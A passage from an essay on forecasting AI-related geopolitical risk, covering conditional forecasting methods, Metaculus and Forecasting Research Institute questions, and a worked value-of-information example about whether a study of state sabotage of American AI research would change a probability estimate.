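That ninefold gap does not mean that a cyberattack on the grid would cause the loss of the wafers. A war over Taiwan would make both likely, so the cyberattack is mostly a sign of war. Forecasts about AI have the same problem. Governments might attack more often after a rival automates its research because rivals tend to automate faster when relations are bad and everyone is racing. A causal forecast has to hold the state of relations fixed and change only the automation. Astral Codex Ten describes how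 AI forecasters could do this by estimating many combinations of background conditions at once, though no one has tested how well it works. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute are practising on Freeciv, a free strategy game, because they can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what follows.

will_aldred (2024) and other Metaculus users have written questions about what happens after AGI arrives. In November 2025, forecasters gave an 8% chance of a world war within five years after AGI. That estimate does not cover a war fought to prevent AGI, because such a war would happen before AGI arrived.

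Secrecy is harder to get around. In 2024 the security think tank IST, working with Metaculus, asked professional forecasters whether the United States or China would put a neural network into its nuclear command systems before 2028, "according to publicly available information as of 2038". A question about sabotage could use the same ten-year delay, so that leaks, trials and memoirs had time to reveal what happened. Forecasters would wait a decade for their score, so organisers would have to judge them on questions that resolve sooner. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, giving more weight to the forecasters who do best.

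The Forecasting Research Institute already runs a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public that could answer the conditional question. In separate rounds, it has asked them how AI would affect AI research (*What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*) and when a major government would restrict the release of a model (*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*). Combining a change in AI research and a government's response in one question would take little extra work.

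### What a study of feasibility would be worth

The same method can be used to estimate how much a credible study of sabotage could change Delaney's estimate. Suppose a forecaster thinks sabotage is equally likely to be easy or hard. If it is easy, China attacks 95% of the time once it is afraid, and 95% of its campaigns cause a six-month delay, so the probability of the attack step is about 90%. If it is hard, China attacks 60% of the time and half of its campaigns cause that delay, so the probability is 30%. The average is 60%, the same as Delaney's figure. The forecaster keeps Delaney's figures for fear and retreat, then reads a study by engineers whose method gives the right answer 80% of the time.

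| What she learns | Attack step | Overall estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 60% | 25% |
| The engineers conclude that sabotage is easy | 78% | 33% |
| The engineers conclude that sabotage is hard | 42% | 18% |
| Sabotage is certainly easy | 90% | 38% |
| Sabotage is certainly hard | 30% | 13% |

The study changes her estimate by seven or eight points, and certainty would change it by about 13. Before reading the study, she shouldn't expect it to raise or lower her estimate on average, because if she did, she should already have changed it.

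The value of information is how much it improves a decision's outcome on average. Suppose an allied government could spend 12 units preparing for a forced slowdown in American AI, and would lose 40 if the slowdown came and it had not prepared. Preparing makes sense if the probability of a slowdown is above 12/40, or 30%. At about 25%, the government does not prepare and expects to lose about 10.1. With the study, it spends 12 to prepare if the engineers say sabotage is easy, and otherwise does not prepare and expects to lose 7.1. Its average expected loss is then about 9.5, so the study is worth roughly half a unit. If preparing cost 16, the threshold would be 40%. No result in the table would raise the probability that high, so the study would be worth nothing to that government.

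Chinese and American leaders would also read a published study. A finding that sabotage is easy would change little if Chinese leaders already thought so. If they had doubted it, the finding could make them more willing to attack, and 33% would then be too low. A finding that sabotage is hard might reassure American leaders enough to stop offering concessions.

The two findings would also leave her with very different amounts of uncertainty. Suppose she still thinks Delaney's figures for fear and retreat could be off by 20 points either way. If she knew that sabotage was hard, the overall estimate would be between about 6% and 22%, because one low probability in a chain keeps the product low whatever the others are. If she knew it was easy, the estimate could be anywhere from 18% to 65%, almost as wide a range as before, and nearly all the remaining uncertainty would be about what leaders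 in Beijing and Washington believe.
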